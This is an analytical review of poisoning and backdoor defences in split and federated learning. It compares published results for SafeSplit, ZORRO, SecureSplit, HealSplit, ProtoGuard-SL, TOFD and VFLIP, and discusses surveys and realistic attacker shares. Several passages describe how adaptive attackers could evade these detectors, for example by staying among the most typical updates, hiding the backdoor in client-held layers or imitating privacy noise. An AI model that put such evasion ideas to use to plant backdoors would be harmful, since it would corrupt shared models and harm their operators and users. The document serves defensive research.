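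The later steps are simpler than their names suggest. The "angular velocity" is the change in angle over one turn, because the time step is set to 1. Dividing it by $2\pi$ to get a "rotational frequency" can't change the ranking. The score reflects how far the angles moved in a turn, not how often they move. Anyone who rebuilds SafeSplit from the conference paper will also end up with a different detector, which makes outside tests harder to interpret.

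### Results on five datasets

Rieger and colleagues used ten clients, two of them malicious, and poisoned 75% of each malicious client's data. The table gives attack success rates and accuracy on clean inputs as percentages. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Success, no defence | Success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
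|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, added mark | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, added mark | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, added mark | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, added mark | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| GTSRB, added mark | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

SafeSplit nearly eliminated every backdoor. The remaining 3.4% on Fashion-MNIST may not be due to a surviving backdoor, since clean models can also misclassify marked images. One clean CIFAR-10 model put 10.5% of marked images in the attacker's target class, partly because the mark hid some of the object.

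Accuracy fell most in the striped-background test, where the defended model scored 6.6 points below the 69.3% reached with neither attack nor defence. It fell by 3.3 to 4.6 points for GoogLeNet, VGG11 and a small convolutional network. SafeSplit reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for all three networks, and also when Rieger and colleagues moved the cuts in ResNet-18 to give the server fewer layers.

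The strength of the attack varied a lot with the share of poisoned data:

| Poisoned share of a malicious client's data | Success, no defence | Success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.3 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| 50% | 88.7 | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| 75% | 59.3 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 24.0 | 0.0 | 64.5 |

The default of 75% was therefore not the hardest setting. Rieger and colleagues suggest that a client with too much poisoned data overfits to the target label, and that honest clients can easily reverse the resulting changes. They didn't test the more interesting cases below 25%, where a malicious update would look more like an honest one.

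The success rate also stayed at 0% as the malicious share varied from 10% to 40% and as the number of clients changed. Other kinds of attack also had little success against SafeSplit. Swapping the labels of two classes succeeded on 22.7% of the affected images without a defence and 3.8% with SafeSplit, while a clean model made the same errors 3.4% of the time. Under an attack designed to maximise the model's loss, accuracy stayed at 64%.

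There is reason for some caution about the many exact zeros. The undefended success rates for the striped-background trigger are all multiples of 1/150 after rounding, which suggests a test set of about 150 triggered images. If none of 150 independent images activates a backdoor, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. The tables also give single figures without any measure of chance variation. In an outside test that also used ten clients, two of them malicious, Dou and colleagues found that their own defence outperformed SafeSplit.

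### Attackers who know the defence

A client that knows how the server scores backbones can try to train a backdoor that scores well. Rieger and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the malicious client's loss:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}}.$$

The first term rewards learning the poisoned data, and the second penalises distance from a reference backbone. The penalties tested were based on the rotational score, the frequency score, both together, or the plain distance between weights. In several tests the attacker had the server's actual backbone, which a real client wouldn't have. SafeSplit kept the attack's success rate at 0% in every test.

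With a weak frequency penalty, the backdoor formed but the server detected it. A strong penalty prevented a useful backdoor from forming, and settings in between produced a scrambled model that the server also rejected. With the rotational penalty, the attack would have succeeded on 51% to 62% of triggered inputs if there had been no defence. This penalty made the attacker look less suspicious on rotation, but the server still detected the attack from the combined scores.

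These tests are worthwhile, and more demanding than those many defences face, but they cover only one family of attacks. The penalties pull the malicious backbone towards a fixed reference, whereas the server only checks whether a backbone is among the six most typical of ten. The tests don't include an attacker who aims only to be among those six, or one who spreads a backdoor over many small changes. Attacking late in training could also help, because Rieger and colleagues found that the gap between honest and malicious scores narrows as the model converges. They recommend stopping training at that point.

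SafeSplit doesn't inspect the tail, so a malicious client might hide the whole backdoor there. Rieger and colleagues tested this by having malicious clients use poisoned batches to train only the tail and send the server gradients only for clean batches, so the backbone was trained only on clean data. The attack's success rate was 0%, even with SafeSplit switched off.

This result supports inspecting the backbone, because the attack seems to need the server's layers to carry the trigger to the output. But the result may depend on how few layers the client holds. In the standard ResNet-18, the tail is a single linear layer, which can only reweigh the features it gets from the backbone. VGG11's much larger tail could learn more by itself. The experiment also leaves out the head, which receives the raw image. A malicious head might learn to make a triggered car's features resemble a bird's before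 they reach the backbone. It is also unclear whether the tail never learned the backdoor or later clients trained it away. If they trained it away, an attacker who took the last turn would have a better chance.

### What the server has to assume and store

SafeSplit assumes that at most $N/2 - 1$ clients are malicious, for example four out of ten. It keeps exactly $N$ backbones, one from each client, so an honest majority of clients is also an honest majority of backbones. An attacker who can register several phones as separate clients could violate this assumption.

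The check is weaker at the start of training. With ten clients, the algorithm always accepts the six backbones with the lowest scores, so it can't reject any until the server has stored more than six. An early attacker would pass unless the operator started from trusted weights or added a separate check for the first round.

Storing ten ResNet-18 backbones takes about 450 MB at four bytes per weight, which a server can easily hold. Rieger and colleagues also have large language models in mind, and ten copies of a seven-billion-weight backbone would take 140 GB at two bytes per weight, unless the server trains and stores only a small set of added weights. Clients also have to store a history. Ten heads and tails take about 0.6 MB for ResNet-18 but 168 MB for VGG11, and every handover exposes the heads and tails of several earlier clients instead of one.

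A system with thousands of clients couldn't keep a backbone for each. It could keep a shorter history, but attackers might then fill half of it by chance. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server keeps backbones from ten randomly chosen clients, five or more of those clients will be malicious in about 3% of checks.

The next client must also wait while the server runs its check. In the runtime tests, which used Python code without parallelism, the time per check grew linearly as the number of clients rose from 5 to 30, reaching tens of seconds. Caching the transformed updates would save much of this time, since only one backbone is new each turn.

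Uneven data is the more serious limit. At an IID rate of 0.6, the most uneven setting, SafeSplit removed the backdoor and reduced accuracy by 2 points, from 59.5% to 57.5%. But each client still drew 60% of its data from all classes. The CIFAR-100 and GTSRB tests used fully even data because there were far more classes than clients. A hospital that treats a rare disease could differ from the others in every round, and the server might reject its update every time. The model would then learn little about that disease, but its overall accuracy would barely fall. Rieger and colleagues don't report how often the server accepted each client's updates, which would reveal this problem.

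### Moving the check to the clients

ZORRO, which Sheybani and colleagues published later in 2025 with several of SafeSplit's designers, keeps the frequency analysis and the rollback but has clients apply them to their own heads and tails. Each client gives the server and the next client a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A malicious client will probably have its poisoned model discarded if it runs the check honestly, and will fail the proof if it cheats.

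ZORRO replaces the majority vote with a score for the size of each model's changes. A client receives three earlier models, adds its own, and scores each by summing the absolute low-frequency changes in the head and tail. It multiplies the newest model's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest model's score by 0.7. It then drops the model with the highest adjusted score, and the next client continues from the one with the lowest.

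Suppose the earlier models score 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest, and an honest client's new model scores 13. The adjusted scores are 14.3, 11, 12 and 9.1, so the oldest model is removed and training continues from the new one. If the new model is poisoned and scores 30, its adjusted score of 21 is the highest, so it is removed and the next client starts from the model that scored 11.

This avoids SafeSplit's fixed quota, since an honest client's update is usually accepted if its size is ordinary. It also doesn't require an honest majority, but it does need at least one clean model to start from. Sheybani and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model, or a first round in which every client trains from the same weights. They report attack success rates below 6%, and less than ten seconds of overhead with a million weights on the client.

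The proof guarantees that the client calculated the score correctly, but a low score is only indirect evidence of honest training. The natural test for ZORRO would be an attack that keeps the head and tail close to normal and puts most of the backdoor into the backbone, as the tail-only attack was for SafeSplit. The two checks cover different parts of the model, so an operator could run both.

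## Detecting poisoning from the activations themselves

A check on the server's weights, such as SafeSplit, produces one result for everything a client did during its turn. Activations give the server a separate vector for every training example, so it can discard a few suspicious examples and train on the rest. The server also has far more vectors to compare. With ten clients, SafeSplit compares ten backbones, whereas the server in Dou and colleagues' main experiments receives activations in batches of 5,000.

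The server can therefore take its majority over examples instead of clients. Suppose a batch contains five activations, each a single number: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and a poisoned 5.0. The median is 1.1, and a filter that keeps everything within 1 of the median removes only the poisoned example, however many clients helped to produce it. If the batch is instead 1.0, 1.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, with the last three poisoned, the median is 4.9. The same filter then removes both clean examples, and the server trains the model only on poisoned ones.

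How close an attacker comes to that point depends on the form of split learning. In vertical split learning, a malicious client may need to poison only 1% of the records to plant a backdoor. In SplitFed, if 20 of 100 equal clients poison everything they send, 20% of the examples are poisoned. In U-shaped split learning, most of a single client's batch can be poisoned.

### One centre for all examples

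SecureSplit, Dou and colleagues' defence for the vertical form, filters the examples in each training round as follows:

1. The server joins the clients' activations for each example into one vector.
2. It compresses each vector to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. It expands the two numbers into a longer vector with a polynomial kernel, which adds products and powers of them.
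4. It takes the median of each coordinate as the centre and finds the smallest radius $R$ that contains at least half of the examples.
5. It enlarges the radius and keeps only the examples inside it.

The enlarged radius is

$$R_{\text{adp}} = R\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the expanded vectors and $\alpha$ is a setting, 1.5 by default. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius is $1.5R$. If $\sigma$ is 4.5, it is only about $1.17R$, because a large variance may be a sign of poisoning. The filter can still discard many clean examples. If the vectors followed a two-dimensional bell curve, a radius of $1.5R$ would contain about 79% of them, so the server would lose about a fifth of its data to remove 1%.

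The server calculates every new coordinate from the same two numbers, so the expansion can't restore detail that the compression lost, although Dou and colleagues describe it that way. But it can exaggerate differences. For example, squaring 1, 2 and 5 gives 1, 4 and 25. The largest number starts four times as far from the smallest as the middle one is, and ends up eight times as far.

On CIFAR-10, the VILLAIN backdoor still had a 61% success rate when the defense kept the half of the original activations closest to their median. Compressing and expanding the activations before selecting the closest half reduced this to 4%. Using the enlarged radius instead gave a 6% success rate, with accuracy 3 points higher. Replacing UMAP with principal component analysis, a standard linear compression method, raised the success rate to 25%.

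It is less clear why poisoned examples should end up far from the centre. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances between separate groups. SecureSplit also uses one centre for all classes, so a clean class that UMAP places at the edge could look as suspicious as a poisoned group.

The defence nevertheless greatly reduced the success of the four published attacks. With one malicious client in four and 1% of the activations poisoned, the attacks succeeded on 2% to 9% of triggered inputs across four image datasets, compared with 43% to 94% without a defence. With three malicious clients in eight, the rates on CIFAR-10 were 4% to 7%. They also stayed below 10% when the attackers poisoned up to 10% of the examples, which is far from a majority.

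The CIFAR-10 accuracy that Dou and colleagues report is surprisingly high for the client model they describe. They list four fully connected layers, which usually do much worse on images than convolutional layers, yet the undefended system reached 84% accuracy under VILLAIN. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 77% under the same attack with VGG19, a convolutional network. Dou and colleagues may have described their network incorrectly, and an independent replication would be valuable.

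Dou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence completely. The attacker uses a binary search to find the strongest trigger that keeps a poisoned example inside the radius. This attack succeeded 5% to 8% of the time with one malicious client, and 14% on CIFAR-10 when three in eight clients were malicious.

The low rates are hard to interpret, because the search selects triggers that should pass the filter and the adaptive attack succeeded 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence. Either the selected triggers were much weaker than the ones in the undefended test, or the server still rejected them, perhaps because its UMAP calculation differed from the attacker's. The search also assumes that a stronger trigger always moves an example farther out, which UMAP doesn't guarantee. An attacker who changed the trigger's pattern as well as its strength might do better.

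### A graph of neighbours

HealSplit, Xie and Lyu's defence for SplitFed, doesn't need a single centre. The server links two activations if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs. It then scores the examples with a version of PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Each example repeatedly passes its score on to its neighbours:

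$$r_k \leftarrow \alpha \sum_{w \in N(k)} \frac{r_w}{d_w} + (1-\alpha)\,v_k.$$

Here $N(k)$ is the set of neighbours of example $k$, $d_w$ is the number of links that example $w$ has, $v_k$ is a base value, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the score comes from neighbours. The server treats examples with unusually low scores as poisoned, using a threshold based on the distribution of scores.

The scores depend heavily on the base values. If $\alpha$ is 0.85 and every base value is 1, an example without neighbours gets a score of 0.15 and stands out. But three poisoned examples linked only to each other each get a score of 1, the same as clean examples in a large, evenly linked group. Xie and Lyu expect poisoned activations to form this kind of tight, isolated cluster. To give the cluster low scores, the server would have to assign higher base values to examples it already has reason to trust.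 Xie and Lyu use a "personalized" set of base values but don't explain how to choose it.

HealSplit replaces suspicious activations instead of deleting them. A generator network learns to imitate the activations that passed the check, and a second network accepts a substitute only if it confidently classifies the substitute under the given label. If a malicious client sends the activation of a handwritten 3 with the label 4, the server can replace the activation with a synthetic one that resembles that of a 4, which makes the label correct.

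On MNIST, with two malicious clients in ten, HealSplit kept accuracy above 92% in all seven attack tests, compared with 97.17% without an attack. The recovery stage contributed a lot to this. When Xie and Lyu removed the training procedure in which two teacher networks guide the network that checks substitutes, accuracy under combined input and activation poisoning fell from 93.88% to 74.38%. Under the same attack, the complete method reached 53.87% on CIFAR-10 and 72.27% on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images. Those datasets are harder to learn, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection.

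HealSplit's protection against false labels was much weaker in the larger test in *TOFD*. With 100 clients, accuracy under false labels alone was 67.17%, down from 96.72% in the original study. Accuracy was 93.59% when the attackers poisoned only the activations. Xie and Lyu also report a noticeable drop in performance when an attacker shaped activations to get ordinary graph scores.

### Comparing examples within a class

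Clean activations vary because they come from different kinds of images. A server with labels can remove much of this variation by comparing activations only within the same class. *ProtoGuard-SL* does this in vertical split learning. For each class, the server takes the median activation as a prototype. It then measures the cosine similarity between each example's activation and every prototype, and checks whether these similarities are normal for the example's class.

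Suppose a typical cat has similarities of 0.9 to the cat prototype, 0.6 to the dog prototype and 0.1 to the ship prototype. A poisoned example labelled "cat" has similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. It is still closest to the cat prototype, but the Euclidean distance between its similarities and the typical cat's is about 0.37. The server ranks the examples in each class by this distance and discards the most distant.

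By default, it discards about half of every class, whether or not there is an attack. The formula gives each example a value of

$$p_k = \frac{\text{number in its class with an equal or larger distance} + 1}{\text{number in its class} + 1}$$

and keeps the example if $p_k$ is above 0.5. In a class of 500 examples with different distances, the server discards the 249 most unusual.

This severe cut seems necessary because the attacker concentrates the poison in the target class. The table shows what different poisoning rates mean for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, if the attacker poisons only that class.

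| Share of all examples poisoned | Poisoned images | Share of the target class poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 10% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 50% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% |

*ProtoGuard-SL* used a poisoning rate of 5%. If this is a share of all examples, as in Dou and colleagues' study, about half of the target class could be poisoned, which is roughly the most the class median can tolerate. Discarding 30% of each class would then leave at least 1,000 of the 2,500 poisoned images in training. In the tests, attacks still succeeded 46% to 69% of the time when 30% was discarded, but only 3% to 6% of the time when 50% was discarded. Comparing examples within a class makes poisoned ones easier to recognise, but they can also form a majority more easily there than in the whole dataset.

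With the default cut, *ProtoGuard-SL* reports attack success rates of 3% to 8% on two image datasets and a bank marketing dataset. Accuracy was at least as high as without a defence, even though the server discarded half of its data. The main experiments don't include an attacker who knows the method.

*TOFD*, designed for SplitFed, checks each client against the majority and also filters individual examples. For each class, the server summarises a client's activations by their average and spread, and measures how far this summary is from a running record of activations that passed earlier checks. Suppose five clients have distances of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0 for the digit 3. The median is 1.1, and the typical deviation from it is 0.1. The fifth client's distance is 2.9 above the median, far beyond the limit of about three standard deviations.

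An honest client with unusual handwriting could also fail this test, so the server runs a second one. It adds the suspicious client's examples to those of the accepted clients and measures how much the combined distribution shifts. If the shift is no larger than that from removing some accepted client, the server accepts the suspicious client. This protects honest clients with a few unusual examples, but it also helps attackers who contribute few examples. Adding 20 examples with a value of 5 to 400 examples centred on 0 moves the average by only 0.24, while adding 100 moves it by 1.

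When a client fails both tests, the server removes only that client's examples farthest from the class average, with a looser limit for classes that naturally vary more. When the attackers poisoned inputs and activations on evenly distributed MNIST data, accuracy was 85.81% with this selective filtering and 77.20% when the server discarded all of a suspicious client's examples in the affected class.

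With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, *TOFD* kept accuracy on evenly distributed MNIST data above 92% under each single attack and above 83% under the combined attacks. On uneven data, its lowest accuracy was 80.48%. Attackers who knew the method and kept their shift within the accepted range partly evaded the filter, and their effect accumulated over time.

### Clients that check each other

The filters above act during training, whereas VFLIP, a method by Cho and colleagues, checks activations when the model makes predictions. It relies on vertical clients describing the same record. If three clients hold parts of a picture of a frog, their activations should be consistent with the fourth client's part.

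A backdoor disturbs this consistency. During training, the attacker adds its trigger to records of the target class, say ships. Later it adds the trigger to a frog, a combination that didn't occur in training. To notice this, the server trains a network called a masked autoencoder on the activations from the last training pass. The network learns to predict one client's activation from the activations of others. The server then checks each new record in four steps:

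1. It predicts each client's activation separately from every other client's activation.
2. It counts a vote against a client whenever the prediction error exceeds that client's average training error by more than two standard deviations (2.5 for one dataset).
3. It removes the activation of any client with votes from more than half of the total number of clients.
4. It uses the autoencoder to reconstruct all the activations from the remaining ones, and passes the result to the top model.

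The server needs neither labels nor clean data for this check, but it needs enough clients. With four clients, a malicious one can receive at most three votes and the server needs more than two to remove it, so the other three must all vote against it. With two clients, each can receive only one vote and the server needs more than one, so it can never remove a client. This is a serious limitation because many vertical systems might connect just two companies.

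Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. Later tests by developers of competing defences found weaker protection. The table compares results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client in four. Cho and colleagues' figures are for attackers who had to infer the labels.

| Study | Attack | Success, no defence | Success, VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP |
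|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | VILLAIN | 87 | 3 | 77 | 75 |
| Dou and colleagues | VILLAIN | 76 | 17 | 84 | 76 |
| ProtoGuard-SL | VILLAIN | 92 | 35 | 80 | 65 |
| Cho and colleagues | BadVFL | 31 | 14 | 77 | 75 |
| Dou and colleagues | BadVFL | 47 | 13 | 80 | 76 |
| ProtoGuard-SL | BadVFL | 89 | 28 | 79 | 66 |

The first two studies agree closely on BadVFL but not on VILLAIN. *ProtoGuard-SL* used a smaller trigger than Dou and colleagues, which may have made poisoned activations harder to detect. The two later studies share an author, Zhihao Dou, so they are not fully independent. Even so, VFLIP reduced the attack success rate by more than half in every row.

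Cho and colleagues' adaptive attacker adds the trigger to some records outside the target class during the last training pass, so that the autoencoder learns to treat the trigger as normal in those records. This slightly raised the attack's success rate against VFLIP, but it also weakened the backdoor because the trigger no longer always appeared with the target label.

### When labels stay with the client

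None of these five methods requires a separate clean dataset, but three of them use labels:

| Method | Form it was built for | What the server compares | Uses labels | Acts during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | Vertical | Each example with the centre of all examples | No | Training |
| HealSplit | SplitFed | Neighbouring examples | Yes, to check substitutes | Training |
| ProtoGuard-SL | Vertical | Each example with its class | Yes | Training |
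| TOFD | SplitFed | Clients and examples within a class | Yes | Training |
| VFLIP | Vertical | Different clients' activations for one record | No | Prediction |

In U-shaped split learning, the server has no labels, so it can't build ProtoGuard-SL's prototypes or TOFD's class summaries. It could still build HealSplit's graph, but couldn't check whether a substitute matched the label. VFLIP doesn't need labels, but it compares different clients' activations for the same record, and U-shaped clients hold different records. The server might try to infer the labels from the gradients it receives, but that would defeat the purpose of keeping the labels on the client.

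SecureSplit can run without labels in the U-shaped form, but it can't detect every attack there. If a client labels an ordinary picture of a cat "dog", the activation it sends is identical to an honest client's. The false label affects only the gradient the client sends later, so a filter on activations can't detect this attack, even if every example has a false label. Backdoors are easier to detect because the trigger usually changes the activation, but a naturally occurring trigger, such as a striped background, may change it very little.

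### Two measurements of SafeSplit

Dou and colleagues adapted SecureSplit to the U-shaped form and compared it with SafeSplit, using ten clients, two of them malicious. They report much worse results for SafeSplit than its developers, Rieger and colleagues, did. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence, Dou and colleagues | SafeSplit, Dou and colleagues | SecureSplit, Dou and colleagues | SafeSplit, Rieger and colleagues |
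|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 32 | 4 | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| MNIST | 92 | 23 | 5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNette | 72 | 15 | 6 | Not tested |
| CINIC-10 | 87 | 27 | 8 | Not tested |

Dou and colleagues state that they followed Rieger and colleagues' configuration and backdoor attack. The undefended CIFAR-10 models also had nearly the same accuracy, 67% and 66.6%. But several details could still differ:

- Dou and colleagues cite the conference paper by Rieger and colleagues, so they may have built SafeSplit from its uncorrected rotation formula.
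- Rieger and colleagues' malicious clients poisoned 75% of their data by default, whereas Dou and colleagues' main experiments poisoned 1% of all examples.
- In Dou and colleagues' main experiments, poisoning began in round 80 of 120. SafeSplit finds it harder to distinguish honest from malicious updates late in training.
- Dou and colleagues' main experiments used batches of 5,000. With ten equal clients on CIFAR-10, each client's pass over its data would be a single training step, which could change what an ordinary update looks like.
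- The trigger may have been different, since neither of Rieger and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 triggers had an undefended success rate close to Dou and colleagues' 94%.

The share of poisoned data may be the most important of these differences, because it affects the two defences in opposite ways. If a malicious client poisons 75% of its batch and SecureSplit examines that batch alone, the median would lie among the poisoned examples and the filter should fail. A success rate of 4% therefore suggests that Dou and colleagues used a lower share or pooled activations from several clients. With two malicious clients in ten, pooling would reduce a 75% share to 15%. A lower share would help SecureSplit, but it might hurt SafeSplit because the attack would change the server's weights less.

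Both measurements could therefore be correct for different attacks. Rieger and colleagues' results are good evidence that SafeSplit works against heavily poisoned clients, but not that it stops every backdoor. Dou and colleagues show that an implementation of SafeSplit can leave a serious backdoor in place, though their results don't establish that SecureSplit would outperform SafeSplit under Rieger and colleagues' original conditions. A fair comparison would run the developers' own code for both defences on the same attacks, with poisoned shares from 1% to 75% and both early and late starts to the poisoning.

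### Privacy measures hide the evidence

The activations that reveal poisoning can also reveal the client's private data. To protect that data, many privacy methods add random noise to the activations before they leave the client. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods for language models, including one that adds noise only to sensitive tokens to preserve more of the model's accuracy.

Noise makes poisoned examples harder to distinguish from clean ones. Suppose a trigger shifts activations by 4 in a direction where clean activations have a standard deviation of 1, so the shift is four standard deviations. If every client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$, and the same shift is only about 1.3 standard deviations. A malicious client can also leave out the noise for its own activations. This might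 make them look suspiciously regular, but the client could imitate the noise whenever that helped it hide.

Noise can weaken the backdoor as well as the detector, though not reliably. Cho and colleagues tested a differentially private training method that limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced VILLAIN's success rate from 87% to 20% when the attacker had to infer labels, but only from almost 100% to 64% when the attacker knew them. BadVFL still succeeded almost every time when the attacker knew the labels.

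Homomorphic encryption is a bigger obstacle. Finding a median or a nearest neighbour requires comparing numbers, which takes much more computation on encrypted data than adding or multiplying them. Liu and colleagues consider the overhead of encryption too high for fine-tuning language models, even without poisoning detection.

Another arrangement in Liu and colleagues' survey places an aggregator between the clients and the server. The aggregator averages the clients' activations and forwards only the average. Averaging also reduces the model's performance. If a trigger shifts one of ten activations by 5, the average shifts by only 0.5, and the server can't identify which client caused the shift. The aggregator receives the separate activations and could run the detector, but clients would then have to trust it with the information they wanted to hide from the server.

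Some privacy methods leave the activations readable. For example, clients can train their bottom models to remove information about the input that the task doesn't need. Liu and colleagues describe a version that limits the information shared between inputs and activations, and report that it helps against both data reconstruction and backdoors. Privacy and resistance to poisoning therefore don't always conflict. But SecureSplit, HealSplit, ProtoGuard-SL, TOFD and VFLIP all report detection results for unprotected activations, so it is unknown how much privacy protection a system could add before these detectors stopped working.

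Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid part of the conflict by letting clients check their own data and prove that they did so correctly. Sheybani and colleagues made ZORRO's proof system modular so that it could also verify other client-side defences. However, SecureSplit, HealSplit and TOFD are effective largely because they compare examples from many clients. A malicious client that checked only its own examples could correctly compute the median of mostly poisoned data, and its proof would still be valid.

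## What surveys and deployed systems add

Most experiments on poisoning in split learning simulate 4 to 100 clients, let the attacker control at least 20% of them, and train on small image datasets. Surveys of the field show which problems researchers have studied this way, but not how many attackers a real system would face. That number depends on who the clients are and what it costs to control them.

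### What the surveys cover

Of the surveys from 2025 and 2026, the one by Shabbir and colleagues explains its method best. They searched five databases with combinations of keywords, then followed citations backward and forward from key papers. They excluded work that didn't explicitly mention split learning, and sorted the rest by strategy, assumptions and effectiveness.

The surveyed research is mostly about privacy. The summary table lists 23 defences, and only SafeSplit is meant to stop clients from planting backdoors. Three others help a client notice a server that hijacks training, and the remaining 19 protect private data or labels. At least six of the roughly 20 attacks in the table are poisoning or backdoor attacks, so research on poisoning has produced more attacks than defences. The table lists 16 of the 23 defences as studied with a single client. Such studies are of little use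 for understanding poisoning, because they include no honest clients for a malicious one to harm.

The search may explain part of the imbalance. Shabbir and colleagues' example keywords include "privacy-preserving" and "inference attacks in split learning", but none mention poisoning or backdoors. VFLIP, the 2024 defence by Cho and colleagues, is missing from the table, perhaps because researchers often call vertical split learning "vertical federated learning".

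Khan and Michalas don't describe how they searched. Their table lists 29 attacks, and they class 11 of them as poisoning or backdoor attacks. Shabbir and colleagues class two of those 11 as adversarial attacks, which cause wrong predictions by altering inputs or activations. Poisoning and backdoor attacks therefore make up 38% of the table, or 31% without those two.

According to both surveys, the main gap is that most work assumes semi-honest attackers. A semi-honest participant follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives, so it can't poison anything. Khan and Michalas compare nine groups of defences, and only one group includes work that considers malicious participants. Shabbir and colleagues also call for tests with attackers who have limited knowledge, and for systems that cope with clients dropping out.

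The gap is wider for language models. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues put an asterisk next to every method designed for large language models or tested on them. About a dozen privacy defences have one, but none of the poisoning attacks, backdoor attacks or detectors does. The survey describes the unmarked methods only as "theoretically transferable".

A survey can show where there is little research, but it can't establish that a defence works, because it repeats results that different groups obtained under different conditions. It can also repeat mistakes, as Shabbir and colleagues do when they print SafeSplit's arccosine formula, which Rieger and colleagues later replaced. Their table lists no public code for SafeSplit or for five of the six poisoning and backdoor attacks, so outside testers may have to rebuild these methods from the papers.

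### Products and demonstrations

Federated learning was in commercial use by 2021. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) mentions its use in Google's Gboard keyboard for next-word prediction, in Apple's Siri for speech recognition, and at the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk prediction. It reports that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice, because it is efficient. The median, Krum and related rules were still confined to research.

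The surveys' examples of split learning are research demonstrations. Shabbir and colleagues cite studies on medical data, groups of drones and text classification, and Khan and Michalas add satellite remote sensing. Liu and colleagues present split fine-tuning as a promising option for companies. The example of the bank and online shop that jointly score borrowers illustrates the vertical form but does not describe a documented system. These examples do not show how widely companies use split learning, since a company can run it without publishing anything.

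### How many phones an attacker can control

*Back to the Drawing Board* is a challenge to the usual assumptions about attackers in federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the settings in earlier studies of untargeted poisoning with those they consider practical:

| | Earlier studies | Phones and similar devices | Companies and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
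| Clients per round | All | A small fraction | All |
| Malicious share | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.1% if they only falsify data, 0.01% if they falsify updates | Falsified updates judged impractical |

Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a price of $25 per device, which would bring the total to over $6 billion. Even 0.01% of clients would mean 100,000 phones and $2.5 million. An attacker could instead infect other people's phones, but would have to evade security software and keep up with changes to the training code. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a larger share of clients, but would probably control the server too.

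These limits are informed guesses based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts rather than recorded attacks, and they assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they knew such systems well, but their employer had an interest in a reassuring answer.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares with plain averaging. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

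| Dataset | Clients | No attack | 0.1% of clients falsify data | 0.01% of clients falsify updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The numbers don't fully support this, because drops of 9 or 10 points are large for an attacker who controls one client in 10,000. The FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent, since a later section of the paper gives drops of about 5 points for false data and 2 points for false updates. The CIFAR-10 figure must rest on some approximation, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

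The way they measure accuracy matters more. They use the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, but they also note that under plain averaging, once the server selects a single malicious client that falsifies its update, all further learning stops. The FEMNIST run had 500 rounds with 50 clients each, or 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server has about a 92% chance of selecting at least one during the run. The reported accuracy may therefore belong to a model from before the attack, which an operator can use only if they saved it.

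Plain averaging is protected mainly by the low chance that the server selects an attacker. With 50 clients per round, about 0.5% of rounds would include one. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round, and at that size about 39% of rounds would include an attacker.

Their case for simple defences is much stronger. Clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept the drop to 1 point or less at the practical shares of malicious clients, and mostly below 1 point even when the share was 1%. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients falsifying updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and the drop with clipping was less than 5 points. Clipping checks each update once, whereas Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round with 5,000 clients. Limiting how much data each client may contribute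 also made false data nearly harmless.

The experiments left out backdoors, so this reassurance doesn't extend to them. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves point out that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

### Later replies

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) makes much the same criticism five years later. It adds that a fixed number of compromised clients can misrepresent an attack's strength, since a real server picks its clients at random. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the practical ranges.

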